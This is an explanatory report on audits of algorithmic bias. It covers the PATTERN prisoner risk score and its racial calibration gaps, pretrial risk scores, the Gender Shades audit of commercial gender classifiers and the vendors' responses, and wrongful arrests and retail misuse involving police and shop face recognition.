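Hester and Labrecque published a rebuilt formula, version 1.3, in December 2021. They kept the developers' method but used the corrected data, and they set the category boundaries to keep the share of prisoners in each category as close as possible to what it had been. The corrections did not make the score noticeably more accurate (AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.79), but they gave each item a weight that the evidence supported.

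The Department of Justice adopted version 1.3 in April 2022. Its *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) also announced new boundaries, or cut points, for the general scales, intended to reduce racial disparities and let more prisoners earn credits. *PATTERN 1.3 Score Sheets*, from the defence lawyers' association NACDL, dates the new boundaries to May 7, 2022. For men, the top of the low-risk range rose from 32 points to 39. The 25-year-old in the example above, with 37 points after his two courses, would have stayed at medium risk under the old boundary.

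The reviews allow a rough before-and-after comparison for men on the general scale. The first figures apply the old boundaries to people released in the 2017 fiscal year, and the second apply the new ones to people released in 2019:

| | Old cut points | New cut points |
|---|---|---|
| Black men, false positive rate | 50% | 41% |
| White men, false positive rate | 24% | 19% |
| Black men, false negative rate | 14% | 23% |
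| White men, false negative rate | 28% | 37% |

The two groups contain different people, but their average scores were close (35.8 and 36.6), so the boundaries probably account for most of the change. Fewer men who would not be arrested again lost the extra credit, but the score missed more of those who would be. The gap between Black and white false positive rates narrowed from 26 percentage points to 22, but the Black rate was still about twice the white rate.

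### The racial differences that remained

The reviewers' main test of fairness was calibration by race, which Flores and colleagues had also checked in COMPAS. If Black women with 30 points are arrested less often than white women with 30 points, the score overstates Black women's risk relative to white women's.

In the National Institute of Justice's December 2021 review, 28 of 48 such comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. The table gives results, in percentage points, for the general scales from that review and the 2024 one. A minus sign means the group reoffended less than white people of the same sex with the same score.

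| Group | Released 2014–15 | 2016 | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | −0.5 | −2.1 | −3.0 | −6.6 |
| Hispanic men | −2.1 | −3.6 | −3.2 | −4.3 |
| Native American men | +13.7 | +15.3 | +14.1 | +12.5 |
| Black women | −5.8 | −7.1 | −6.4 | −7.9 |
| Hispanic women | −5.8 | −5.3 | −4.4 | −4.4 |
| Native American women | +12.2 | +11.8 | +13.0 | +11.1 |

For Black men, a difference too small to be statistically significant in the first group grew to more than 6 points in the last. The reviewers applied version 1.3 to every group, so changes to the formula did not cause the growth. Everyone in these groups had left prison before PATTERN came into use, so its effects on prisoners cannot explain the growth either, and the score was already becoming outdated before any prison used it. Changes in whom the police arrest are one possible cause.

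These averages understate the problem at the boundary between low and medium risk, where it matters most. With the boundary drawn as in the December 2021 review, 54% of white women at that point reoffended, but only about 44% of Black and Hispanic women with the same score did. The violence scale instead underestimated risk for Black men relative to white men. Black men were about 5 percentage points more likely to be arrested for violence than white men with the same score. The large underestimates for Native Americans may come partly from missing records, since tribal reservations reportedly did not have to send arrest data to the national system until recently.

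The reviewers calculated the changes needed to make the predictions equal. On the women's general scale, the bureau would subtract about 6 points from Black women's scores and 4 from Hispanic women's, and add 16 to Native American women's. The bureau would have to use race explicitly, and many Native American women would lose credits, perhaps because of a gap in police records. The reviewers recommended further study instead.

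New cut points could not solve this problem, because moving a boundary does not change how people with the same score compare. Version 1.3 could not solve it either. Before the launch, the department said the changes would "neither exacerbate nor solve these racial bias issues", according to WABE's *Justice Department works to curb racial bias in deciding who's released from prison*. In 2023 the Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a way to count new convictions instead of arrests. The National Institute of Justice hoped this would reduce some of the differences, but in August 2024 it did not know when the data would be ready.

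### What compulsory review achieved

The legal duty to review PATTERN led to corrections that outside pressure probably could not have produced. Hester and Labrecque needed the developers' code and individual prisoners' records to find the errors, and a private vendor could have refused to provide either. Publication also lets anyone read the footnote in which the department reduced its promise from 14,170 people to 1,745, although this visibility did not stop the department from making the reduction.

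Review worked best on errors with an agreed correction. Nobody defended the doubling of points for criminal history, and the bureau was due to finish rescoring the affected prisoners within about six weeks of the report. The faulty weights were not replaced until April 2022 because the new ones needed approval. The Act requires racial disparities to be reduced as far as possible but lets the department decide what is possible. In the fourth review, the National Institute of Justice called these differences its "leading concern" and found that they had worsened for Black men and women.

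The reviews also became less frequent, appearing in January 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024. The next review was to be the first to include people whom prisons had scored with PATTERN before release, and so the first test of the system in use. In January 2026, a list of official reports on the Bureau of Prisons website showed no newer review.

Better scores help prisoners only if the bureau acts on them, and the evidence suggests that it often does not. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Federal Prisons* (2026) that the bureau had not done all its risk assessments on time and lacked accurate data on who had taken part in courses. A month later, GAO's *Actions Needed to Better Achieve Financial and Other Benefits of Moving Individuals* (2026) reported that, of 29,934 people who had earned time towards a move to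 a halfway house or home confinement, the bureau had not applied all of it for 21,190. That is several times the number of people whom the scoring errors had moved between the low and medium risk categories.

### Pretrial risk scores

Many American courts use similar scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. In July 2019, the same month the department released PATTERN, 27 academics published a statement called *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*. They argued that the scores rest on arrest and conviction records that reflect unequal policing, and that violence by people awaiting trial is too rare for a score to pick out the few who will commit it. They did not think better statistics would solve these problems and urged courts to pursue other reforms.

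The PATTERN reviewers ran into the same problem with rare events. They pointed out that rating every woman as minimum or low risk for violence would be right 95% of the time. Of the women released in 2019 whom PATTERN rated medium or high risk for violence, only 18% were arrested for a violent crime within three years.

In February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, a non-profit organisation that had been a leading promoter of risk scores as an alternative to money bail, withdrew its support and said the scores could no longer be part of its plan for a fair pretrial system. Courts and legislatures decide whether to use the scores, and they generally did not abandon them. New Jersey, which had introduced one across the state in 2017, kept it. In November 2020 California's voters rejected a law that would have replaced money bail with risk assessment. The bail industry, which stood to lose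 its business, had paid for much of the campaign against the law, so the vote is weak evidence of the academics' influence. Local courts in California could still use risk scores alongside bail.

Defenders of the scores say critics compare the scores with an ideal instead of with the alternatives. Money bail keeps people in jail because they are poor, and a judge without a score still predicts what the defendant will do, using a method nobody can audit. Some also dispute the usual evidence of bias. Sharad Goel and colleagues, whom the PATTERN reviewers quote, argue that unequal false positive rates often reveal more about the underlying populations than about the algorithm. This argument rebuts complaints based only on false positives, but not the PATTERN result for Black women, who reoffended less often than white women with the same score.

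## Commercial face analysis after the Gender Shades audit

No law required companies that sold face software to check how well it worked for different groups. In 2018 two researchers showed that products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, a Chinese company, made far more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with anyone else. All three companies released new versions within about six months of a private warning, and a second test found large improvements. Researchers still cite the case as an audit that worked. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of bias in image generators, uses it as evidence that public evaluations can prompt meaningful changes. But the audit probably did not cause all of the improvements, and IBM and Microsoft later dropped the feature the researchers had tested.

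### Guessing gender from a photograph

Face detection software establishes whether a picture contains a face. Facial analysis software guesses characteristics such as age, mood or gender. Facial recognition software works out who somebody is, either by comparing two pictures, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it, or by searching a large collection, as the police do with a picture of a suspect. The Gender Shades audit tested only how well software guessed gender, so an error means that the software labelled a woman as a man or a man as a woman, not that it mistook one person for another.

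Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was building an art installation that followed people's head movements when she found that the commercial program she was using did not work reliably for people with darker skin. According to the question-and-answer page of MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* project, she then tried her own photograph on several companies' demonstrations. Two detected no face, and the other two got her gender wrong.

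One person's photograph proves little, so Buolamwini assembled a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with known answers. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) explain in *Gender Shades* that existing collections of faces contained too few dark-skinned women to measure how well software worked for them. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark held the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors developed to judge the risk of sunburn. The researchers called types I to III "lighter" and types IV to VI "darker". They recorded gender from names, titles and appearance, and used only two categories because the products offered only two.

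Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran the portraits through the three products in April and May 2017. The table gives the share of each group that the software labelled wrongly:

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |
| Face++ (Megvii) | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |

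MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* reports that two of the products had error rates of 46.5% and 46.8% for women with the darkest skin, type VI, which is little better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

A vendor could easily have missed this, because the overall error rate depends on who is in the test. In IJB-A, a benchmark that the US government released in 2015, lighter-skinned men make up 59.4% of the people and darker-skinned women only 4.4%. If IBM's error rates for the four groups stayed the same, its overall error rate on that mix of people would be:

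(0.044 × 34.7%) + (0.160 × 12.0%) + (0.202 × 7.1%) + (0.594 × 0.3%) = 5.1%

IBM could have reported 95% accuracy on such a test without noticing that its product failed with one darker-skinned woman in three.

The African portraits were generally less sharp than the European ones, which might have explained the result. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis for South Africa alone, where the pictures were of good quality and both groups sat for the same kind of portrait. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there with men or lighter-skinned women, but it mislabelled 23.8% of darker-skinned women. The zero error rate for lighter-skinned women is rough because the South African portraits included only about 27 of them, but picture quality clearly was not the main cause of the errors. The researchers were more cautious about attributing the errors to skin colour itself, since facial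 proportions or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training data could have produced the same pattern.

### A private warning before publication

The researchers sent their paper, with the company names removed, to the three companies on December 19, 2017 (December 22 according to the project's own page). The *New York Times* named the companies on February 9, 2018, and Buolamwini presented the results at a conference on February 24.

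This procedure follows CERT/CC's recommendation for security holes, which is that the finder tells the vendor first, allows time for repairs and then publishes. Raji and Buolamwini later proposed that auditors adopt it as "coordinated bias disclosure". Early publication of a security hole helps attackers, but few people could exploit the news that a program mislabels women. For auditors, the main benefits are that the company has less reason to be hostile and that its reply can appear alongside the finding. Naming several competitors together also adds pressure, since a company that does nothing will look worse than a rival that makes repairs.

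Megvii had not answered by February 6. Microsoft replied that it had already taken steps to improve accuracy and was investing in research on bias. IBM said it had spent the past nine months on a replacement trained on different data and would release it within weeks. IBM also tested the replacement on its own copy of the benchmark, and Buolamwini presented those results together with her own.

### The re-audit of August 2018

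On August 21, 2018, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, of the University of Toronto, ran the same portraits through the three products again. They also tested software from two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon was selling its Rekognition software to the police, and Kairos was a small Miami company that had commented publicly on the first audit. In the table, the gap is the difference, in percentage points, between a product's error rates for the groups it served worst and best. The days are counted from the private warning.

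| | Days to new version | Error for darker women, 2017 | Error for darker women, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 66 | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 189 | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ (Megvii) | 190 | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos | not named | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not named | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 31.4 |

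IBM released its new version first, on about February 23, the day before Buolamwini's conference talk, but improved the least. That version still mislabelled one darker-skinned woman in six. Microsoft and Megvii took almost three times as long and nearly closed the accuracy gaps between groups. Every product still had its highest error rate on darker-skinned women.

None of the three companies had to sacrifice accuracy elsewhere. Overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and results for lighter-skinned men, which had been almost perfect, barely changed. This made the fix much easier to agree on than a change to COMPAS. Everyone also accepted the right answer for each portrait, and a more accurate product is easier to sell. Better software classified the same photographs more accurately, which ruled out the suggestion that cameras simply cannot capture dark skin well enough.

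The re-audit excluded photographs in which the software found no face. A product that failed to detect many dark-skinned women would therefore look better than it was. Buolamwini had first encountered this failure with her own picture.

IBM reported that the new version of its software had an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the re-audit found 16.97%. The figures differ because IBM counted only answers in which the software was more than 99% confident, while the auditors counted every answer. To use invented numbers, if the software is that confident about 60 of 100 photographs and gets 2 of them wrong, and gets 15 of the other 40 wrong, its error rate is 3.3% on the confident answers and 17% on all of them. A customer who follows IBM's method makes few mistakes but has no usable answer for 40 people. In the original audit, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned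 faces but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women, so a strict cutoff would probably discard more of their photographs.

### How much the audit caused

IBM's improvement is the hardest to credit to the audit. Ruchir Puri, a senior IBM engineer, told MIT Media Lab in February 2018 that his team had worked on the new model for eight or nine months and that it "isn't specifically a response" to Buolamwini's paper. That would put the start of the work around mid-2017, months before the researchers contacted IBM. The researchers may still have influenced how IBM tested the model and when it released it. A year later, Puri spoke of "a very fruitful relationship" with Buolamwini (O'Brien, 2019, *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI*).

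The evidence that the audit led to a fix is better for Microsoft than for Megvii. In its announcement of June 26, 2018, Microsoft referred to recent concerns about gender and skin tone and pointed readers to the Gender Shades project. Its developers had expanded the training data, collected new pictures with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the gender classifier. They aimed these changes at the reported error, which a routine update would be unlikely to do. Microsoft said that errors for people with darker skin had fallen by "up to 20 times". On the auditors' portraits, errors for darker-skinned women fell about fourteenfold, which is fairly close to the company's claim. Megvii's release followed a day later. The company gave no public explanation, so only the timing and the size of the change connect it to the audit.

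Face software was improving quickly in 2018, so every product might have become fairer without the audit. Amazon and Kairos were meant to help test this, and FedScoop's *Study finds biases in Amazon Rekognition's facial analysis tool* called them "a kind of control group". Their results in August 2018 looked like those of the named companies a year earlier, which suggests that progress in the industry had not solved the problem by itself. But nobody had tested either product in 2017. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31% in August 2018 and could have been 50% a year earlier, which would be a bigger drop than IBM's.

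The two companies also knew about the research. Kairos had responded to it publicly, and its chief executive later said it had inspired a new algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*. Kairos released that algorithm in October 2018, too late for the re-audit to measure. Buolamwini had written to Amazon in June 2018. The company did not reply directly, and a retest a couple of months later showed no improvement.

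Another worry is that companies had improved their products only on the benchmark. The researchers had not given it to anyone before the re-audit, but the portraits were on parliamentary websites, the paper explained how to collect them, and IBM had done so. The portraits later circulated so widely that *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) warned that companies might in effect have trained their products on them. In the same study, however, Microsoft's product was 96.3% to 99.8% accurate across four demographic groups on a different set of photographs, so its good results were not limited to the parliamentary portraits.

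The audit likely caused much of Microsoft's improvement, but IBM would probably have released a better model without it.

Fixes can also be narrow. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warned that audits may push companies to improve only on the task that auditors test. Later tests suggest that a system that does well on formal portraits can still fail on the pictures people actually submit. *Two-Face* (2021) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ on photographs altered in several ways. Amazon and Face++ showed their largest disparities on pictures made to look like newsprint. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) tested five systems, three of them commercial, on a new collection in which more than half the faces came from the Global South. Every system was less accurate for women from the Global South.

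### Amazon's dispute with the auditors

Amazon had already defended Rekognition against one outside test. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition to search for all 535 members of the US Congress in a database of arrest photographs, which AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, says contained 25,000 pictures. The software wrongly matched 28 members, about 5%, with people who had been arrested. Gizmodo Australia reported that Amazon objected that the ACLU had not disclosed its data or method, and that Amazon said it encouraged police to use a higher confidence threshold.

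When the re-audit appeared in January 2019, Amazon was more combative. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at AWS, called the research "misleading" in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He mainly objected that the auditors had tested facial analysis and drawn conclusions about facial recognition, a separate feature that uses different technology and training data. *Note to Press* (2019), from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, made the same complaint about the press coverage.

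Wood was right that a gender error rate does not measure how often Rekognition would identify the wrong suspect. However, Amazon also sold gender classification as a feature, and it mislabelled almost a third of darker-skinned women, so it was faulty whatever the police did with the rest of the product. In April, 26 researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and a former principal scientist at AWS, published a defence of the audit. They argued that bias in one kind of face software is a reason to look for it in the other. Tests of facial recognition by the US standards agency NIST later supported their argument. Wood's distinction also did not apply to the ACLU's experiment, which had tested recognition directly.

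Wood also objected that the auditors had used an outdated version, because Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018. The re-audit took place in August, before those improvements. Buolamwini replied that customers sometimes keep using old versions and asked how many had moved to the new one, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*.

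The two sides also disagreed about confidence thresholds. Wood said that no one could interpret the results without knowing the threshold, and that the police should accept only matches with at least 99% confidence. The auditors had used no threshold and had taken the label that the software scored as more likely. Buolamwini pointed out that software can give a wrong answer with high confidence, and that many users keep the default settings. A sheriff's office in Oregon, one of Amazon's few publicly known police customers, then said that it did not set or use a confidence threshold. The audit's method was closer to this customer's practice than Amazon's recommendation was.

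In the first of two tests of its own, AWS used the new version to classify the gender of more than 12,000 people, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant differences in accuracy. According to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*, the 26 researchers answered that ethnicity is a poor substitute for skin type. People in one ethnic group can have very different skin types, and an average for "African American" faces could hide poor results for the darkest. Outsiders also could not check the pictures.

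In the second test, AWS compared parliamentary portraits with a million other faces and found no false matches at the 99% threshold. That result means little because AWS did not report how many true matches the software missed at such a strict threshold.

Wood also said that Amazon could not reproduce the audit and that the researchers had ignored its offers to collaborate. The open letter replied that the data were available under licence, and that IBM and Microsoft, which could not agree to the licence, had obtained comparable results by following the published method. In *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing*, Buolamwini (2019) asked Amazon to stop supplying the police and to submit its models to NIST. Wood had said that Amazon would welcome work with NIST, but that nobody could download Rekognition and test it outside Amazon's cloud.

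The argument was partly about what the auditors wanted. Buolamwini had told Amazon in June 2018 that even a flawless product could harm historically marginalized communities if the police used it. A better gender classifier would not have satisfied her, and Amazon could reasonably conclude that accuracy figures were only part of the campaign, though that does not make the figures wrong.

### Photographs of people who had not agreed

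IBM, Microsoft and Kairos all attributed the problem mainly to data. If software was trained on too few images of dark-skinned women, the obvious remedy is to add more, which requires a great many photographs of real people.

IBM's best-known contribution was Diversity in Faces, a collection of about a million pictures that it released in early 2019 to help researchers study how faces vary. Puri told O'Brien that the company's exchange with Buolamwini had informed the collection. IBM took the pictures from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, choosing those with Creative Commons licences, which allow other people to reuse a work. But the photographer grants the licence, and the person pictured may not know about it. Flickr users who had shared holiday or wedding photographs years earlier could not have agreed to their use in face research.

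Raji and colleagues treat this as an ethical problem for auditors as well as for IBM, because an audit meant to protect a group can end up harming it. A company under pressure to perform better on dark-skinned women has a reason to collect images of their faces, and the resulting product may track them better. The gains in the re-audit did not come from Diversity in Faces, which came later. IBM's 2018 model used a different set of half a million images, and Puri did not say where they came from.

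The auditors' own benchmark had a milder form of the same problem. They had chosen politicians because these are public figures whose official portraits carry few restrictions. European data-protection law now covers many of the pictures, and the Algorithmic Justice League, the organisation Buolamwini founded, no longer distributes them. The League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* offered the products' original outputs instead. Researchers can use these to reanalyze the 2017 results, but not to test a current product.

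### From repair to withdrawal

In January 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that a ban on all government use of facial recognition "clearly goes too far". In June 2020, within weeks of the police murder of George Floyd and the protests that followed, three of the audited companies announced limits on their facial recognition products. IBM shut down its service and said it was leaving the market. Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for at least a year, and in 2021 it extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to the police until Congress passed a law regulating it.

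The protests explain the timing of the companies' announcements far better than the 2018 audit does, but Gender Shades had given campaigners evidence to use. Amazon shareholders cited it in a letter asking the company to stop selling facial recognition to the police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, mentioned it in letters to federal agencies. The limits the companies announced applied to facial recognition, whereas the audit had tested gender classification. The pauses at Amazon and Microsoft did not by themselves change that feature.

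Microsoft later announced that its general-purpose face service would stop inferring gender, age and emotional state. The Algorithmic Justice League gives 2023 as the date for retiring the gender classifier. Unequal accuracy was probably not the main reason, since Microsoft had the smallest gap of any company in the re-audit. Software with only two gender categories will mislabel some people however well it is trained, and Buolamwini and Gebru had already noted that such products take no account of transgender people. If Microsoft kept to the 2023 date, it removed the feature about five years after making the best-documented repair in this case.

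IBM's product still had a gap of almost 17 points in the re-audit, and the company left the market less than two years later. The League reported in 2023 that IBM no longer produced any facial recognition or analysis software. IBM's former customers had to find another supplier or do without the service, and no audit tested whether the replacements were better.

Amazon kept Rekognition's gender classifier. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) tested it and found it the most reliable of three systems. It was correct for every woman in the pictures classed as attractive but for only 89% of those in the pictures classed as unattractive, and in the second group it was least accurate for Asian women. The audits of 2018 and 2019 had not examined this difference, and Amazon had never had to respond to it.

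## Face recognition used by police and shops

The Gender Shades audit tested software that guesses gender, but police and shops use software that identifies people, and its mistakes are more likely to lead to an arrest. Police search collections of photographs for people who look like a suspect, and some shops compare their customers with pictures of suspected thieves. In 2019 US government scientists showed that many of the programs on sale made more false matches for some groups than for others. Vendors have since produced better programs, but the police force or shop still decides how similar two faces must be before the software reports a match, and what staff may do next.

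### How a search produces false matches

According to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, face recognition software converts each face into a numerical template and scores how similar any two templates are. In *one-to-one verification*, the software compares two pictures, such as a traveller's face and a passport photograph. In *one-to-many search*, it compares one picture, called the probe, with every picture in a database and lists the closest. If the person in the probe is not in the database, everybody on the list is a false match.

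A false match at a passport gate lets an impostor through, whereas one in a police search points police to someone whose photograph is on file but who may know nothing about the crime.

Searches also offer many more chances of error. If the chance of a false match in a single comparison is *f*, the chance that a search of *N* pictures returns at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

If a face recognition program wrongly matched two different people once in every ten million comparisons, a search of 180,000 pictures would return the wrong person about 2% of the time, and a search of 19 million would do so 85% of the time. The rise is usually less steep in practice, because errors cluster on faces that resemble many others. Still, a program that rarely fails at a passport gate can fail often in a large search.

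Users limit false matches by setting a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test by Britain's measurement institute of software that the police use, gives these results for a database of about 180,000 pictures:

| Threshold | Person not in the database: search returned somebody else | Person in the database: search found them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |
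| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |

If police ran 1,000 searches, half of them for people in the database, then at a threshold of 0.80 they would find 495 of those 500 people and get only wrong names in about 14 of the other searches. At 0.70, they would find 499 but get only wrong names in 163. With the lower threshold, they would find four more suspects, but about 150 more searches would lead nowhere or to the wrong person.

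The laboratory used fairly clear photographs. A true match may score low in a blurred still from a security camera, so a high threshold would miss more real suspects than the table indicates. The police therefore have a legitimate reason to want a lower threshold, provided that somebody checks the results carefully.

### The NIST tests

In a NIST study, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms for differences between demographic groups. The algorithms came from 99 developers and were tested on 18 million pictures of 8 million people, according to the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. In one-to-one comparisons, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Algorithms developed in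 Asia showed a smaller gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the pictures used in training affect the gap.

The campaign blog Privacy SOS points out that only 2 of the 13 tests in the NIST study examined searches. Those two tests used 1.6 million FBI mugshots. Price (2019) reproduces the agency's summary in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*. NIST found that false positives were more common for African American women, though not with every algorithm, and that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

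A buyer in 2019 could therefore have avoided much of the problem by choosing a better product. The Security Industry Association, which represents companies in the business, went further and argued that "undetectable" differences in the best products called claims of inherent bias into question. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks all face recognition is equally biased, but it does little to help people on file with a police force that uses a worse product or an old version.

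The leading products have not closed every gap between groups either. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face comparison software, cites a Federation of American Scientists figure for the top-performing system in March 2025. That system's false positives were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. These narrow groups differ in age, sex and region at once, so the figure does not show that gaps have grown since 2019. If the rate for the men was tiny, a rate 358 times as high may still produce few false matches at a passport gate, but it could produce many in a search of millions of faces.

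### Detroit's rules on using a match

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. The state police had run a face recognition search on a still from the shop's security video, and it returned his old driving-licence photograph. A detective put the photograph in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who picked Williams although she had seen the thief only on the video. Officers handcuffed him outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

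The line-up added little independent evidence to the face recognition match. The search finds people on file who resemble the thief, so a witness who then looks for the thief among six photographs tends to choose the person the search found. Detroit's policy already described matches as leads only, but officers could feel that a line-up of this kind had confirmed one. In February 2023, they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after another search and another photo line-up.

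Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. Officers may no longer arrest anyone on a face recognition match alone, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. Before they put a matched person's photograph in a line-up, they need independent evidence linking that person to the crime. The city also promised to train officers on the technology's higher error rates for people of colour, and to review cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

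These terms changed what officers may do with a match but left the software unchanged. There seem to be no published figures on whether wrongful arrests have fallen in Detroit. Only three cases were publicly known before the settlement, so a fall would be hard to detect.

The settlement binds only Detroit. In Florence, Kentucky, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Osorio's complaint alleges that the force's own policy barred officers from identifying a suspect by a face recognition match alone. On November 6, 2026, a federal judge allowed his suit against the detective to continue. The judge held that an arrest based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI is unconstitutional,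 and that the detective did not have immunity at this stage. Other courts need not follow the ruling, but the risk of a lawsuit gives officers more reason to check a match than a policy alone does.

A wrong match can lead to months in jail. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) covers a $10 million lawsuit by a Tennessee woman who spent six months in detention over bank thefts in North Dakota. US Marshals arrested the woman, surnamed Lipps, at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen wrongful arrests in the US linked to the technology in recent years. The real number is probably higher,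 since people can complain about a search only if they learn of it.

### Rite Aid

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition between 2012 and 2020 to spot customers it suspected of earlier thefts. In July 2020 Reuters reported that the chain had installed the system in about 200 shops, and that in New York and Los Angeles these were mostly in poorer, non-white neighbourhoods. Rite Aid told Reuters that it had switched the system off, partly because of a wider debate in the industry. The big technology companies had announced their own limits on face recognition only weeks earlier, so Reuters's reporting was probably one cause of the decision but not the only one.

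The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, took action against Rite Aid in December 2023. According to its complaint, the company's staff and contractors had built a list of tens of thousands of people, often from poor security footage or pictures taken on phones. When the system matched a customer to the list, it sent an alert to employees' phones, and they might then follow the customer, order them to leave or call the police. The system produced thousands of false alerts, which were more likely in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. In one five-day period it matched a single picture more than 900 times in over 130 shops across the country, more shops than one person could have visited in that time. On another occasion staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

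The FTC mostly blamed the way Rite Aid used the software. The company did not test the software's accuracy before installing it, enforce any standard for the pictures, train staff properly or track false alerts. A better algorithm would have made fewer mistakes with the same pictures, but Rite Aid still would not have known how many mistakes it was making.

The FTC's order banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years. It also required the company to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them, and set conditions for other biometric systems, including testing and notice to customers. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had ended the programme before the investigation began. The order therefore did not stop a system still in use, but through it the agency warned other retailers about what it would consider unfair. Rite Aid closed its last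 shops in 2025, long before the ban was due to end.

### The UK Police National Database

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs, which forces share through the Police National Database. The Home Office, the interior ministry, reports in its *Summary* (2025) of the National Physical Laboratory's test that police run around 25,000 searches a month. It bought the search software from Cognitec. A trained operator must look at the results, and an investigating officer must then review any match and seek other evidence.

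The laboratory recruited 401 people from agencies for film extras and from the Police Cadets, a youth organisation. It searched for them among custody photographs of equal numbers of men and women, and of Asian, Black and white people. For each group, the table gives the share of searches at the strictest threshold that found a person who was in the database. It also gives the share of searches at two lower thresholds that wrongly returned somebody when the person was absent.

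| | Found, threshold 0.90 | False match, threshold 0.80 | False match, threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 96.9% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 92.1% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the false matches disappeared for every group, but the software missed about one in six Black men who were in the database. So errors still fall unevenly across groups at a strict threshold, though missing a suspect is a different kind of harm from falsely accusing someone.

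The people falsely matched are already on file, and they usually belong to the same group as the person in the probe. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who they would be if probes had the same demographic mix as police arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the wrong top candidates but only 1% of arrests in the figures it used. White men would make up 29% of the wrong top candidates and 69% of arrests. Black women are presumably much rarer in the real database than in the test one, which would lower their share of the wrong candidates.

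### The threshold that went up and came down

The police knew about the problem more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the *Guardian*, draws on internal police documents. Police chiefs received the laboratory's results in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches returning a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once effective tactic had become much less useful, and the council reversed its order the following month.

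This was a real fix. It needed no new software and lasted about a month.

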